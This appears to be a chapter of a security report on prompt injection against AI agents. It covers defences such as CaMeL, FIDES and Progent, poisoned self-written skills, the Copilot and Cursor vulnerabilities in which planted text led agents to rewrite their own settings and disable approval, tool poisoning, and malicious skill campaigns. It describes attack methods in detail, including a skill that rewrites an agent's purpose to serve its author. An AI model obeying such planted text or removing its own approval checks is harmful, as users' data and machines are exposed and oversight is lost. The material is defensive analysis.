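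### Wrong labels and forged facts

A label records where a value came from but doesn't guarantee that the value is true. If the company marks a supplier's database as trusted and someone at the supplier enters a false account number, the number still passes every check.

Labels offer some protection against agent data injection, in which an attacker forges a record such as an email from a colleague. The software can label the parts of an email before any model reads them. If an attacker writes a fake second email inside the body of the first, the fake gets the body's untrusted label, however convincing it looks. Labels don't give this protection if a developer has labelled the whole tool result as trusted.

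The adaptive evaluation paper identifies the assignment of these first labels as the weak foundation of the approach. In the released version of FIDES, a value that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted. Text that a user pastes from a web page gets the same trust as the user's own request. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but they warn that this can weaken the guarantee. If an attacker's document got past the classifier, the system would treat it as trusted.

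### What an attacker can still do without adding a call

A policy on tool calls does not protect a person who reads a false summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses defences with formal definitions, confirms that an injection does not add a tool call in a two-model agent but can make an answer wrong, which the program then uses. In Costa and colleagues' example, an email causes the model that reads it to produce an empty summary, which the agent sends to a colleague as requested. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such harms from its aims.

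Information can also leak through the order of calls. Suppose a program opens one web page if a confidential file mentions a merger and another page if it doesn't. Neither request contains secret text, but the website's owner can tell from the page opened whether the file mentions a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* constructs such a case, in which labels on the data don't stop an attacker from learning whether a private value is 1.

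FIDES doesn't protect against this. Costa and colleagues prove that it prevents direct flows of secret data to places an attacker can see, but they accept indirect flows, because stopping them would mean forbidding almost any visible call after the agent had read a secret. CaMeL's developers showed two working leaks in their own system, including one in which the attacker triggers a program error. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a language designed for security, partly because an error can change which code a Python program runs next, which makes it hard to guarantee where information goes.

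### Writing the policies

CaMeL's developers say that users must write and maintain the rules that define who counts as an approved contact, who may read each document and which tools need trusted arguments. This work grows with every tool the agent acquires. Strict rules produce constant requests for approval, but loosening them lets attacks through. Willison, after two decades in application security, wrote that any system that asks ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

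CaMeL's policies also have a narrower weakness, because each one checks a single call at the moment it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent may disconnect a computer only after a colleague approves. If the program contains no approval step, CaMeL doesn't detect this until the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after hours of analysis. Checking one call at a time also makes it hard to enforce a rule that every incident ticket must eventually be closed or passed to someone else.

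Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. It maps every path the program could take and uses model checking, an exhaustive search, to look for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes that path to the planner, which rewrites the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs. CaMeL's checks still run afterwards, because some facts, such as an email's actual recipient, become known only during the task.

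### An adaptive test of an out-of-band defence

Most of the evidence for these systems comes from attacks that existed before the defences did, and Nasr and colleagues had already shown the weakness of such tests. In June 2026, researchers at LaunchSafe, which makes security tools for agents, published *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, in which they attacked a defence called Progent.

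Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. Unlike with CaMeL, a company can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and may loosen them after reading a tool's output. The researchers targeted this model with planted text that presented the harmful action as harmless, already approved and necessary, hoping the model would add it to the permitted calls.

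The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote the rules. The researchers took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications, combined them with every injected task for that application and ran the whole study three times. They left out the travel tasks because the model got stuck in very long loops. These are the average attack success rates:

| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
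|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office tasks add nothing to the comparison, because the small model read the planted text and went on answering the user's question with or without Progent. Excluding those tasks, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

The adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one, and its small rise in banking was within the variation between runs. The researchers suggest that wording designed to reassure the model that wrote the rules may also have made the injected request less forceful, so the agent followed it less often. A low success rate could therefore reflect a weak attack as well as a strong defence.

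Under the standard attack, Progent reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

The results agree with those of Progent's developers, who used GPT-4o and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks. But the results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a determined attacker. The researchers wrote one attack template by hand and, unlike Nasr and colleagues, did not use an automated search to improve it. They didn't test attacks that use the model's internals or attacks that, like parameter poisoning, stay entirely within the permitted calls. They also didn't test CaMeL or FIDES, in which no model can loosen the rules during a task. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe is building its own products on this kind of defence.

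The researchers propose a fuller test in which the attacker knows the policy and tries to forge the origin of data, trick the user into approving a call and extract information through the order of calls. They would count successful attacks, completed tasks and requests for approval. When they published, nobody had run an independent test of that kind across these defences.

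## How an agent's toolset changes, and why injected instructions then last

The policies in CaMeL, FIDES and Progent refer to particular tools, so writing them requires knowing which tools the agent has. That is easy for a bookkeeper's assistant whose tools are always an inbox, a file store and a send-mail function. It is harder when users keep adding tools, and harder still when the agent writes tools itself. If an agent can change its own toolset, text planted in one email can affect what the agent does long after the conversation containing that email has ended.

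### Four ways to gain a tool

A user can connect the agent to a tool server, usually through MCP. The server's tools then join the toolset, and the harness adds their descriptions to the model's input. Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft code editor, also copies a server's own instructions into the model's base prompt, according to its release notes, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). The editor could already discover servers that the user had installed for another program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, but this release turned that feature off by default.

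A user can also install a skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers and found that researchers use "skill" for at least six different things, from program functions to plain-language advice. One common form is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which holds written instructions and may come with code. In March, GitHub (2026) announced plugins for Visual Studio Code that install skills and tools together, so a user can add several tools with one decision.

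The agent may write the tool itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives three research examples. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes JavaScript functions and keeps them as skills. CREATOR separates making a tool from using it, and Alita builds new MCP services when a task needs them. Among products, the open-source assistant Hermes writes Python skills from its conversations with users.

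Finally, the agent can edit its own configuration. Coding assistants often keep their settings, server lists and standing instructions in ordinary files, and an agent that can edit a program's files can often edit these too. A one-line change may add a server, or it may remove the approval step for a tool the agent already has, letting the model use that tool in ways the user never allowed.

Attackers can publish malicious servers and skills and wait for people to install them. An attacker who can only plant text in an email or a web page may also get a tool added if the agent can install, write or configure tools without asking.

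### A formal description of a changing toolset

Lin and colleagues define a tool as a triple (*d*, *f*, *π*), where *d* is the description, *f* is the code that runs and *π* is the protocol for calling it. The model usually doesn't see *f*, so someone can change the code without changing how the tool looks to the model.

They write the change in the toolset from one step to the next as

*T*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*T*ₜ, *τ*ₜ, *r*ₜ).

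Here *T*ₜ is the toolset at step *t*, *τ*ₜ is the record of what the agent read and did during that step, and *r*ₜ is feedback, such as whether the task succeeded. The update Φ consists of four operations: creating a new tool for a task, selecting the best tool from the toolset, refining a tool by rewriting its description or code after feedback, and reusing a tool made for an earlier task on a new one.

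When an agent updates its toolset, Φ depends on *τ*ₜ, which includes every email and web page the agent opened. An attacker who wrote one of those emails has therefore supplied part of the input that determines the next toolset. This can't happen with a fixed toolset, where *T*ₜ₊₁ equals *T*ₜ whatever the agent has read. The feedback *r*ₜ may not catch a malicious tool, because a tool that finishes the user's task and also leaks data still gets credit for finishing the task.

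Lin and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if it changes in response to feedback, keeps the changes across sessions and makes them without a person approving each one. An assistant whose owner installs every skill by hand falls outside this definition, and its owner has a chance to refuse a harmful change.

### From one session to many

When the bookkeeper's assistant has a fixed toolset and no memory, starting a new session removes the planted invoice from the model's input. The attacker still has the bank statement he stole, but he has to get the assistant to read his text again before he can steal another.

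Now suppose the assistant saves procedures that seem useful. After dealing with the planted invoice, it writes a skill for processing supplier invoices that includes a step to send the latest bank statement to the attacker's address. The next month, the bookkeeper asks about a different supplier, and the assistant loads the skill and sends the attacker the new statement. The attacker has done nothing more, and deleting his email after the skill was saved wouldn't have prevented this.

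This delay defeats several defences that work on outside text. A detector that screens tool outputs will find nothing in the second month's invoices, because the instruction is now in the assistant's own skill. The model may also give the instruction more weight, because the agent loads a skill in order to follow it, whereas text from an email has the lowest rank in OpenAI's hierarchy. Li cites ClawSafety, a study of personal agents with broad access, which showed that skill files can become a highly trusted channel for injection. FIDES would label the email as untrusted, but the label protects the bookkeeper next month only if the harness stores it with the skill and restores it when the skill is loaded.

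Greshake and colleagues showed a simple form of this in 2023, when their mock assistant picked up an attack again from its own notes. Lin and colleagues distinguish such notes, which the model reads as text, from saved code. A poisoned note has to influence the model each time the agent retrieves it, whereas poisoned code does the same thing on every call, and the model may see only a harmless description of it.

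Lin and colleagues also argue that toolsets work like a ratchet, in that agents gain capabilities and almost never give them up. This seems too strong as a general claim, since Li's survey lists pruning among ten common operations on skill libraries, and some research systems repair or remove old skills. But pruning for usefulness removes tools that fail or go out of date, so it would keep a skill that processes invoices correctly while leaking bank statements. Storing skills does give defenders one advantage, because a skill file stays on disk, where somebody can read it.

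### How combinations multiply

A new tool can also be dangerous because of the tools the agent already has. Lin and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email. Each does only what its description promises, but an agent with both can send a private file to a stranger.

An agent with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of tools. Doubling the toolset roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 190 with 20 tools to 780 with 40. Adding a twenty-first tool creates 20 new pairs. The number of groups of three tools grows faster, from 1,140 with 20 tools to 9,880 with 40.

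Most of these combinations are harmless. The number of pairs that could leak private data is the number of tools that can read it multiplied by the number that can send data out. If 3 of the 20 tools can read private data and 2 others can send data out, there are 6 such pairs. If both numbers double along with the toolset, there are 24.

The bookkeeper's company could break Willison's lethal trifecta by removing the send-mail tool. Months later, the assistant might write a small tool that looks up a supplier's tax number on a public website. A reviewer who examined only that tool probably wouldn't see it as a way to leak bank statements, but its web requests could carry them out, which completes the trifecta again. FIDES's secrecy labels could block the leak, but someone would first have to write a rule that treats the new tool as a way to send data out of the company.

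### Coding assistants that rewrote their own settings

In 2025, researchers showed that planted text could get two widely used coding assistants to change their own configuration. In both cases the change let the attacker run commands on the developer's computer.

The first assistant was GitHub Copilot. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, by Johann Rehberger, one of the people who found the flaw, describes what happened in Visual Studio Code. Copilot could create and edit files in the project folder without approval, and its edits went straight to disk. One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental option to approve every tool call automatically. Rehberger put an instruction in a source code file. When he asked Copilot about the file, Copilot turned on that option, and the editor stopped asking for confirmation. Copilot then ran a command he had chosen, which opened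 the calculator in the demonstration.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft published its advisory for CVE-2025-53773, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), on 12 August. It rates the flaw "Important", with a score of 7.8 out of 10, credits three finders and says that nobody was known to have exploited it. The fix was version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022, which is a different program from Visual Studio Code. The advisory does not name the setting or explain what the update changed.

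According to the Visual Studio Code release notes, which don't mention the CVE, the editor's agent had to ask from 11 September before editing system folders, files outside the project, and files whose names begin with a dot, which usually hold settings. The developers also renamed the automatic approval option, so that anyone who had turned it on had to do so again, and added a warning that they called "deservedly scary-looking". They said they made both changes because people had been enabling the option without thinking enough about the consequences.

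The option is still available, and since early 2026 users have been able to switch it on by typing a command in the chat. GitHub suggests using it with a sandbox for terminal commands. A user who types the command has at least chosen to turn the option on, which the user in Rehberger's attack had not.

The other assistant was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor keeps its list of MCP servers in a settings file. According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the public record for CVE-2025-54135, the agent needed approval to edit an existing settings file of this kind but not to create one. If a project had no server list yet, planted text could lead the agent to write one with the attacker's server in it. Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, says an attacker could then run code directly by adding it as a new server.

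Abu (2025) described the attack for Aim Labs, which had also found EchoLeak, in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*. Cursor automatically started the servers on its list, so the attacker's command ran as soon as the list changed. Aim Labs found that a suggested edit to the list took effect even if the user rejected it. According to SC Media, Aim Labs told Cursor about the flaw on 7 July. The flaw is scored 8.6 out of 10 in the public record, which lists version 1.3.9 as the fix, while Abu gives 1.3.

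Approval rules for particular files are ordinary code, so an attacker's wording has no effect on them. But the developers have to identify every file that needs protection and every way an agent could access it. Rehberger found that Copilot could also write to a file of automated tasks and add malicious servers. He pointed out that developers often run several agents in one project folder, where one agent could rewrite another's settings.

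Cursor soon had a related problem in its command-line agent. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cyber security institute's database, says that planted text could change a protected settings file on systems that ignore capitalization in file names, where a program can open the same file under more than one spelling. Ari Marzuk, another of the finders Microsoft credited, claimed in a November 2025 social media post that he had bypassed the Copilot fix and that Microsoft had issued a further one. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces the post.

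### OpenClaw and Hermes compared

Coding assistants weren't supposed to rewrite their own permissions, but other agents change their toolsets by design. Lin and colleagues compared two of these, OpenClaw and Hermes, which are open-source assistants that people run on their own computers and talk to through services such as Telegram or Slack. Both have long-term memory and skills, but they learn in different ways.

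OpenClaw learns only through optional plugins. The plugin that Lin and colleagues examined saves only experiences that pass a set threshold, and it stores them as data, which can influence the model later but can't run as code. New tools stay in a queue until the user approves them. Hermes learns continuously, using a second agent that reviews the conversation every few turns and writes skills as Python files without asking the user. Hermes's scanner checks skills installed from its public hub but, by default, not the skills Hermes writes itself.

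The researchers prepared 40 attack scenarios, ten each for corrupting the agent's behaviour, exposing confidential system data, exhausting its resources and violating users' privacy. They ran each scenario three times, using OpenAI's GPT-5 for both agents.

| Route into the toolset | Check on the route | Result for 40 payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes writes a skill after a conversation | None by default | All 40 saved |
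| Hermes installs a skill from the hub | Scanner | 1 blocked |
| OpenClaw adds a tool | User approval | All 40 held for approval |

In one scenario, a document that Hermes retrieved contained an instruction to send login tokens to an outside address. The reviewing agent wrote a skill that recast this step as a function for validating tokens, which disguised it. The scanner did not flag the skill when the researchers tested it on the installation route. It flagged three other payloads in one run out of three, but those attacks still succeeded.

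According to the paper's abstract, the scanner blocked 2.5% of attacks on the route by which Hermes teaches itself. The detailed results show that this figure, one payload in 40, comes from the installation route, and that the scanner never ran on the self-teaching route. The conclusion contradicts both, reporting that the scanner blocked five of eight payloads.

Lin and colleagues counted a payload as "persisted" when Hermes saved it to disk as a skill. The count doesn't measure how often Hermes later chose that skill for another task, or whether the harmful step then worked. On this route, only GPT-5's refusal to write a skill could block it, so the result of 40 out of 40 mainly measures how readily GPT-5 wrote what the conversation suggested.

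The figure also isn't a success rate for indirect injection, because some of the published payloads are messages from the user rather than text from an outsider. In one, the user mentions being stressed and seeing a therapist, and Hermes writes a skill that looks for signs of the user's emotional state. That is a serious privacy problem, but nobody attacked the agent. Other scenarios, such as working out a user's location from scheduled tasks, don't obviously depend on a saved skill.

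OpenClaw's perfect result calls for the same caution. Its payloads went through the plugin installation route, so the test did not measure what an outsider could do by poisoning the data that OpenClaw learns from. Lin and colleagues also counted a payload as blocked when it reached the approval queue, although the user could still let it into the toolset. Choi and colleagues had found that approval requests can repeat the attacker's false account of what a command is for.

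The test covers one version of each product, one model and payloads that the researchers wrote themselves. A new release of Hermes could turn on the scanner for every skill, although a scanner that stopped one payload in 40 would add little protection. The weakness most likely to recur in other agents is the rule behind the default, which is that Hermes trusts any skill it wrote itself, even when the idea came from a stranger's document.

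## Malicious tools and skills made by others

Hermes wrote its harmful skills itself, on the user's computer, but most users also install tools and skills written by strangers. When an attacker publishes a tool, the users who install it bring his text into their agents themselves, so he doesn't have to plant an email and hope that an agent finds it. An agent that wraps outside code as a tool takes the same risk.

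### Tool poisoning

Whoever runs an MCP server writes its tool descriptions, which stay in the model's input for the whole session. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that these descriptions can contain hidden instructions, and named the attack "tool poisoning".

Suppose the bookkeeper's company connects a server that offers a currency converter. The converter's description covers how to convert euros to dollars, but it also requires each request to include the text of the latest bank statement in an extra field. When the bookkeeper asks for the price of an invoice in dollars, the model opens the bank statement with the company's own file tool and copies it into the field. The harness sends the request, including the statement, to the server, which returns the correct price.

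Invariant Labs demonstrated a malicious tool that added two numbers and also took a file containing a private key for logging in to other computers. The agent, Cursor, asked the user to approve the call but showed a simplified version of what it was about to send.

A model that has learned to ignore instructions in tool outputs may still follow instructions in tool descriptions. It has to follow descriptions to use tools correctly, and they can have much higher priority than tool outputs, as they do in Anthropic's API. The two-model designs have the same weakness, because even CaMeL's planner needs to know what each tool does. A policy check could still block the call to the converter if someone had written a rule about who may receive bank statements.

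The server's owner can also make a tool malicious after users approve it. An MCP server sends its tool descriptions each time the harness requests them, so the owner can offer a harmless converter and change its description a month later. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull. If the harness records only that the user approved a tool with a certain name, it won't request approval again.

#### One server's text, another server's tool

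All the tool descriptions are in the same model input, so text from one server can change how the model uses a tool from another. The converter's description might claim that the mail tool must send all invoices through a new address because of a fault. The model could then misdirect the bookkeeper's mail with the company's own mail tool without calling the converter, so the log would show only calls to a trusted tool.

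Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack with a mail tool. In a second demonstration of it soon afterwards, a server offered a harmless tool and changed the tool's description once the user had approved it. The new description led the agent to send out the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, genuine WhatsApp server.

MCPTox, a benchmark published in August 2025, measured how often poisoned tool descriptions work. It contains 1,312 cases, built from 353 tools on 45 real MCP servers, in which a poisoned description tries to make the agent misuse a genuine tool. Of the 20 models tested, attacks succeeded most often on OpenAI's o1-mini, in 72.8% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack because, according to the paper, they follow instructions better.

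All 20 models are now old. Newer models may do better, but their low attack success rates come mainly from tests with text planted in emails, web pages and other outside content, so the rates are weak evidence of how well these models resist attacks through tool descriptions.

### What a skill adds

A skill gives its author more ways to attack than an MCP tool does. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) describes three stages in which an agent takes in a skill. At the start of a session, the agent reads the skill's name and short description. When a request matches the description, it loads the instructions in SKILL.md, then runs any scripts they call for. The scripts run on the user's computer with the user's permissions.

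Most of the malicious content in skills is in the instructions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, labelled 632 harmful or vulnerable features in 157 malicious skills. Of these features, 84.2% were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in scripts.

Defences against prompt injection don't transfer well to skills. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) point out that these defences look for instructions among data, or try to keep the two apart. But a skill consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, and a malicious skill contains a few more from the attacker.

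A skill can be harmful even when neither its instructions nor its code looks harmful alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, describe a skill for editing PowerPoint files whose last step tells the agent always to run a backup script. The script uploads the finished presentation to an outside server. A backup step and a script that uploads a file are both ordinary, but together they leak the user's presentation. The server's address contains the name of SkillJect, a research system that generates such attacks, so researchers probably made this example.

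#### A skill that returns at every start-up

A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Developers use hooks for routine tasks like loading a project's settings. Guo and colleagues found a skill called project-init whose setup script added a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings. From then on, every new session fetched code from the attacker's server and ran it.

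The attack would continue even if the user stopped using the skill, because the harness runs the hook whether or not the model loads the skill. The attacker could also change the code on his server at any time. Malware has long used the operating system's list of start-up programs to keep running, but an administrator who checks that list wouldn't find a hook in an agent's settings file.

#### A skill that rewrites the agent's purpose

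In another case, two skills described the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent". An accompanying script edited the agent's own prompt, replacing the sentence that stated its purpose with one about serving the skill's author and his project. The script also added instructions to collect other agents' prompts and spread the project to those agents.

Guo and colleagues treat this as an attack on the agent itself because it changes the goal by which the agent interprets later requests. They don't report that it ever took over a real user's agent. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the security company Snyk, lists the same two skills as confirmed malicious, but notes that the first took no malicious action as such. It added hidden characters to the agent's messages and tried to persuade the agent to abandon its safety rules.

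Attacks on an agent's goals, identity or order of instructions are rare. They made up only 12 of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from the wild. Most of the others used the agent to deliver ordinary malware.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. In early 2026, Koi Security reported a large malware campaign there, which became known as ClawHavoc.

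The attackers published skills in bulk. Guo and colleagues report that submissions to the main skill marketplaces rose from under 50 a day to over 500 within weeks, so it was unlikely that anyone could read them all. Zhao and colleagues later traced 552 malicious ClawHub skills to two publishers, one with 354 and the other with 198. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found another account that used a program to generate more than 40 skills from a single pattern.

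Attackers disguised the entries as things people were already looking for. About a third of Guo and colleagues' 703 skills targeted cryptocurrency users, and many of these tried to steal wallet keys directly. Others offered help with Google Workspace or trading on prediction markets, or had names one letter away from ClawHub's own. Download counts were a poor guide to safety because publishers can inflate them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills with large counts.

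Guo and colleagues found that 607 of the 703 skills used a false prerequisite to get the malware running. One skill for Google Workspace looked normal except for a section near the top, which listed a program called openclaw-agent as required and gave a link to an archive and its password. When a user asked for help with a spreadsheet, the agent loaded the skill and read that it had to install the program first. It could then run the program itself or tell the user to run it. The name made the program look like part of OpenClaw, and the password stopped malware scanners from inspecting the archive's contents.

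This resembles an old type of phishing email, in which a message from the "IT department" asks an employee to install an urgent update. Here the message goes to an agent whose job includes installing missing software. A user who knows not to trust such emails may still trust the same request from their own assistant.

These reports count skills, and nobody has published a reliable count of victims. Inflated download figures can't supply one.

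### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of malicious skills range from 76 to 1,184. They differ mainly because researchers counted different things, in different places and at different times.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, searched seven marketplaces and confirmed 400 malicious skills. The table sets their count beside four others.

| Who counted | When collected | Where | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
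|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi Security | Early February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | By March 2026 | Seven marketplaces | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April 2026 | ClawHub | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |

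The two audits from early February examined the same marketplace within days of each other, but Koi counted more than four times as many malicious skills. Much of the difference is because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed each case by hand and write that they had no time to review everything their scanner had flagged. The scanner found a critical problem in 534 skills, but that isn't a count of malicious skills either, because a critical problem may result from carelessness.

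Koi's count later rose above 824 as ClawHub grew past 10,700 skills, according to reports that Zhao and colleagues cite. The Chinese security company Antiy then counted 1,184, the total the attackers had uploaded during the campaign. Such a total includes skills that the marketplace has since removed, while a snapshot counts only the skills present at the time.

The campaign totals also include many copies. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 reported malicious skills from ClawHub's public archive, and only 100 remained after they removed identical ones. A count of 1,184 uploads doesn't mean 1,184 different attacks. Copies still matter to users, because each extra listing is another chance for someone to install the malware.

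Liu and colleagues used the strictest test. They narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 suspicious ones by pattern matching, with help from a language model, then ran those in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait. They counted a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved there and two reviewers agreed that the behaviour was deliberate. A single actor who imitated well-known brands was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills.

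They rightly call their count a lower bound. Each container ran for at most 60 seconds, and when they rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed suspects, most had triggers that had not fired in that time. In this sample, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. If that rate holds for all the unconfirmed suspects, the test missed about 80 such attacks. The first stage may have missed others. When Wang and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' pipeline on 100 known malicious skills, mostly from campaigns on ClawHub, it caught nine.

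Wang and colleagues searched a deduplicated collection of skills for threats that nobody had yet reported. They flagged 620 skills, reviewed them all by hand, and confirmed 400 as malicious. Their count therefore probably overlaps little with the campaign totals. Adding the two would still not give the number of malicious skills, because nobody knows how many each search missed.

Zhao and colleagues flagged 2,473 skills in the April snapshot, ran them to collect evidence, and confirmed 627 by hand. The two large publishers supplied 88% of these. Wang and colleagues had found in March that ClawHub had already removed many of the skills named in public reports, so it isn't clear why so many of the two publishers' skills were still in the snapshot. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 still appeared in ClawHub's records, 19 labelled "malicious" and four "suspicious". ClawHub had therefore removed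 nearly all of these listings within three months, but this doesn't remove the copies people have installed.

Even expert reviewers disagree about whether some skills are malicious. Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 skills that their detector or a comparison method had flagged in a set of 134,934. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as security testing tools and 27 as false alarms, and couldn't agree on the remaining 121.

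After campaigns and copies are taken into account, malicious skills usually seem to make up well under 1% of these marketplaces, though the share can jump when one attacker uploads hundreds. The risk to users may be higher than this share, because users don't choose skills at random and attackers copy popular ones.

### What scanners catch and miss

Several marketplaces check skills before or after publishing them. ClawHub uses its own checking system and VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through many antivirus programs. Skills.sh uses checks from three security companies. Wang and colleagues still found 262 malicious skills across these two marketplaces and a third that also claims to screen its entries.

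To evaluate the scanners, Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills. A language model wrote 3,214 of them by adding known attacks to genuine skills. The researchers ran each generated skill with a real agent in a container to check that the attack worked or that the agent noticed and refused it. For harmless examples, they used the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
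|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus programs | 21.6% | 0.1% |

A language model reads a skill's instructions and scripts together, so it can notice that a calculator doesn't need the user's passwords. But many legitimate skills install software, run commands or ask for a login token, and the model flags many of them too. Antivirus programs and fixed rules look for known patterns, such as a particular program or a suspicious line of code. They raise few false alarms but miss attacks written as plain-language instructions.

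The false-alarm rates make the better scanners hard to use as automatic gates. At these rates, Sentry's scanner would raise roughly 16,000 alarms on a marketplace like the one in the April snapshot. About 4% of them would be correct, and a person would have to check them all.

VirusTotal's true false-alarm rate is probably higher than the measured one. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal, so most skills that it would have flagged were never in the sample.

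#### The choice of test changes the ranking

On the 703 skills from the wild alone, VirusTotal detected 87.9% and AI-Infra-Guard 74.0%. Most of those skills use a false prerequisite to deliver known malware, which antivirus programs are built to recognise. VirusTotal detected 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of the 33 that stole passwords and keys by other means. An attacker who stopped using known malware would avoid most of its checks.

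A scanner's results also depend on who tests it. Wang and colleagues built MalSkills, a detector that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, settings and scripts. In their own test on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, it caught 92% of the malicious ones and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues tested MalSkills with five other language models to compare it with their own detector, SCS, which turns a skill's instructions into a simple program and analyses that together with the scripts. MalSkills caught 93.7% of the malicious skills on average, but its precision implies that it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. SCS caught 95.2% and flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless ones.

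Results for Cisco's scanner vary similarly. It caught 96% of malicious skills in a test by Wang and colleagues, where it used a language model, and 15% in a test by Etteib and colleagues, who describe it as matching keywords and patterns. Etteib and colleagues' test favoured their own detector, because the 78 examples came from skills they had already flagged.

Nobody designed the malicious skills in these tests to get past a particular scanner. Adaptive attacks broke most injection detectors with designs similar to these scanners'. A skill's author also has an advantage over someone who sends a planted email, because he can download the public scanners and revise his skill until it passes.

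#### Reusing detectors built for other attacks

A company's existing prompt-injection detector may not work well on skills. Guo and colleagues tested six detectors on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Attention Tracker, which looks for text that draws a model's attention away from its original instructions, flagged every skill in both groups. DataSentinel flagged 3,979 of the harmless skills. MELON flagged only 59 harmless skills, but it caught just 14.4% of the malicious ones.

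Tools that look for malicious software packages did no better. Combining the two kinds of tool didn't help either, because neither can check whether the code matches the skill's stated purpose. If a skill counts as malicious when either tool flags it, the false alarms add up, and if both must flag it, most attacks get through.

Etteib and colleagues have a small language model read the whole skill, and their software picks out the passages that most attract the model's attention as instructions. A stronger model then judges only those passages. Scanning all 134,934 skills cost an estimated $34 in fees for the stronger model, compared with $76 for having it read every skill in full. The method also caught 68 of the 82 disguised attacks that the reviewers confirmed, while full reading caught 37. A short malicious passage is easier to overlook in pages of ordinary documentation.

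These figures cover only malicious skills that one of the two methods found, so they don't show how many both missed. In the laboratory, where Etteib and colleagues knew which skills were malicious, the method caught 11 of 21 and raised no false alarms.

#### Attacks outside the scanned files

Even a perfect check of a single skill would miss some attacks, because a harmless-looking skill can tell the agent to install a second one that contains the attack. Etteib and colleagues examine each skill separately, so they detect the first skill only if its instruction to install the second looks suspicious.

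Running a skill helps detect attacks that depend on hard-to-read code, but only if the test triggers them. Some attacks activate only on a particular date or in response to a particular file or request, and some malicious skills run harmlessly when they detect a test environment.

A skill can also fetch its instructions from the internet when it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that regularly checked the Moltbook website for a new version and replaced its own files. They don't call it malicious, but whoever controlled the website could change what the agents of its 1.5 million users did. Similar remote loading appeared in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills and in 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. A scan of such a skill checks only the instructions the website supplies that day.

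### Signing and pinning

A publisher signs a tool by using a private key to compute a signature from the tool's files. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those files. Signing and pinning don't test whether a tool is harmful, so they have no detection rate.

A signature would stop an attacker who alters a well-known company's skill on its way to the user, or who uploads a fake under that company's name, if the user's software knows the company's real key. It wouldn't have stopped ClawHavoc, because the attackers wrote their own skills and could have signed them. A valid signature from an unknown account proves only that the account's owner published the skill.

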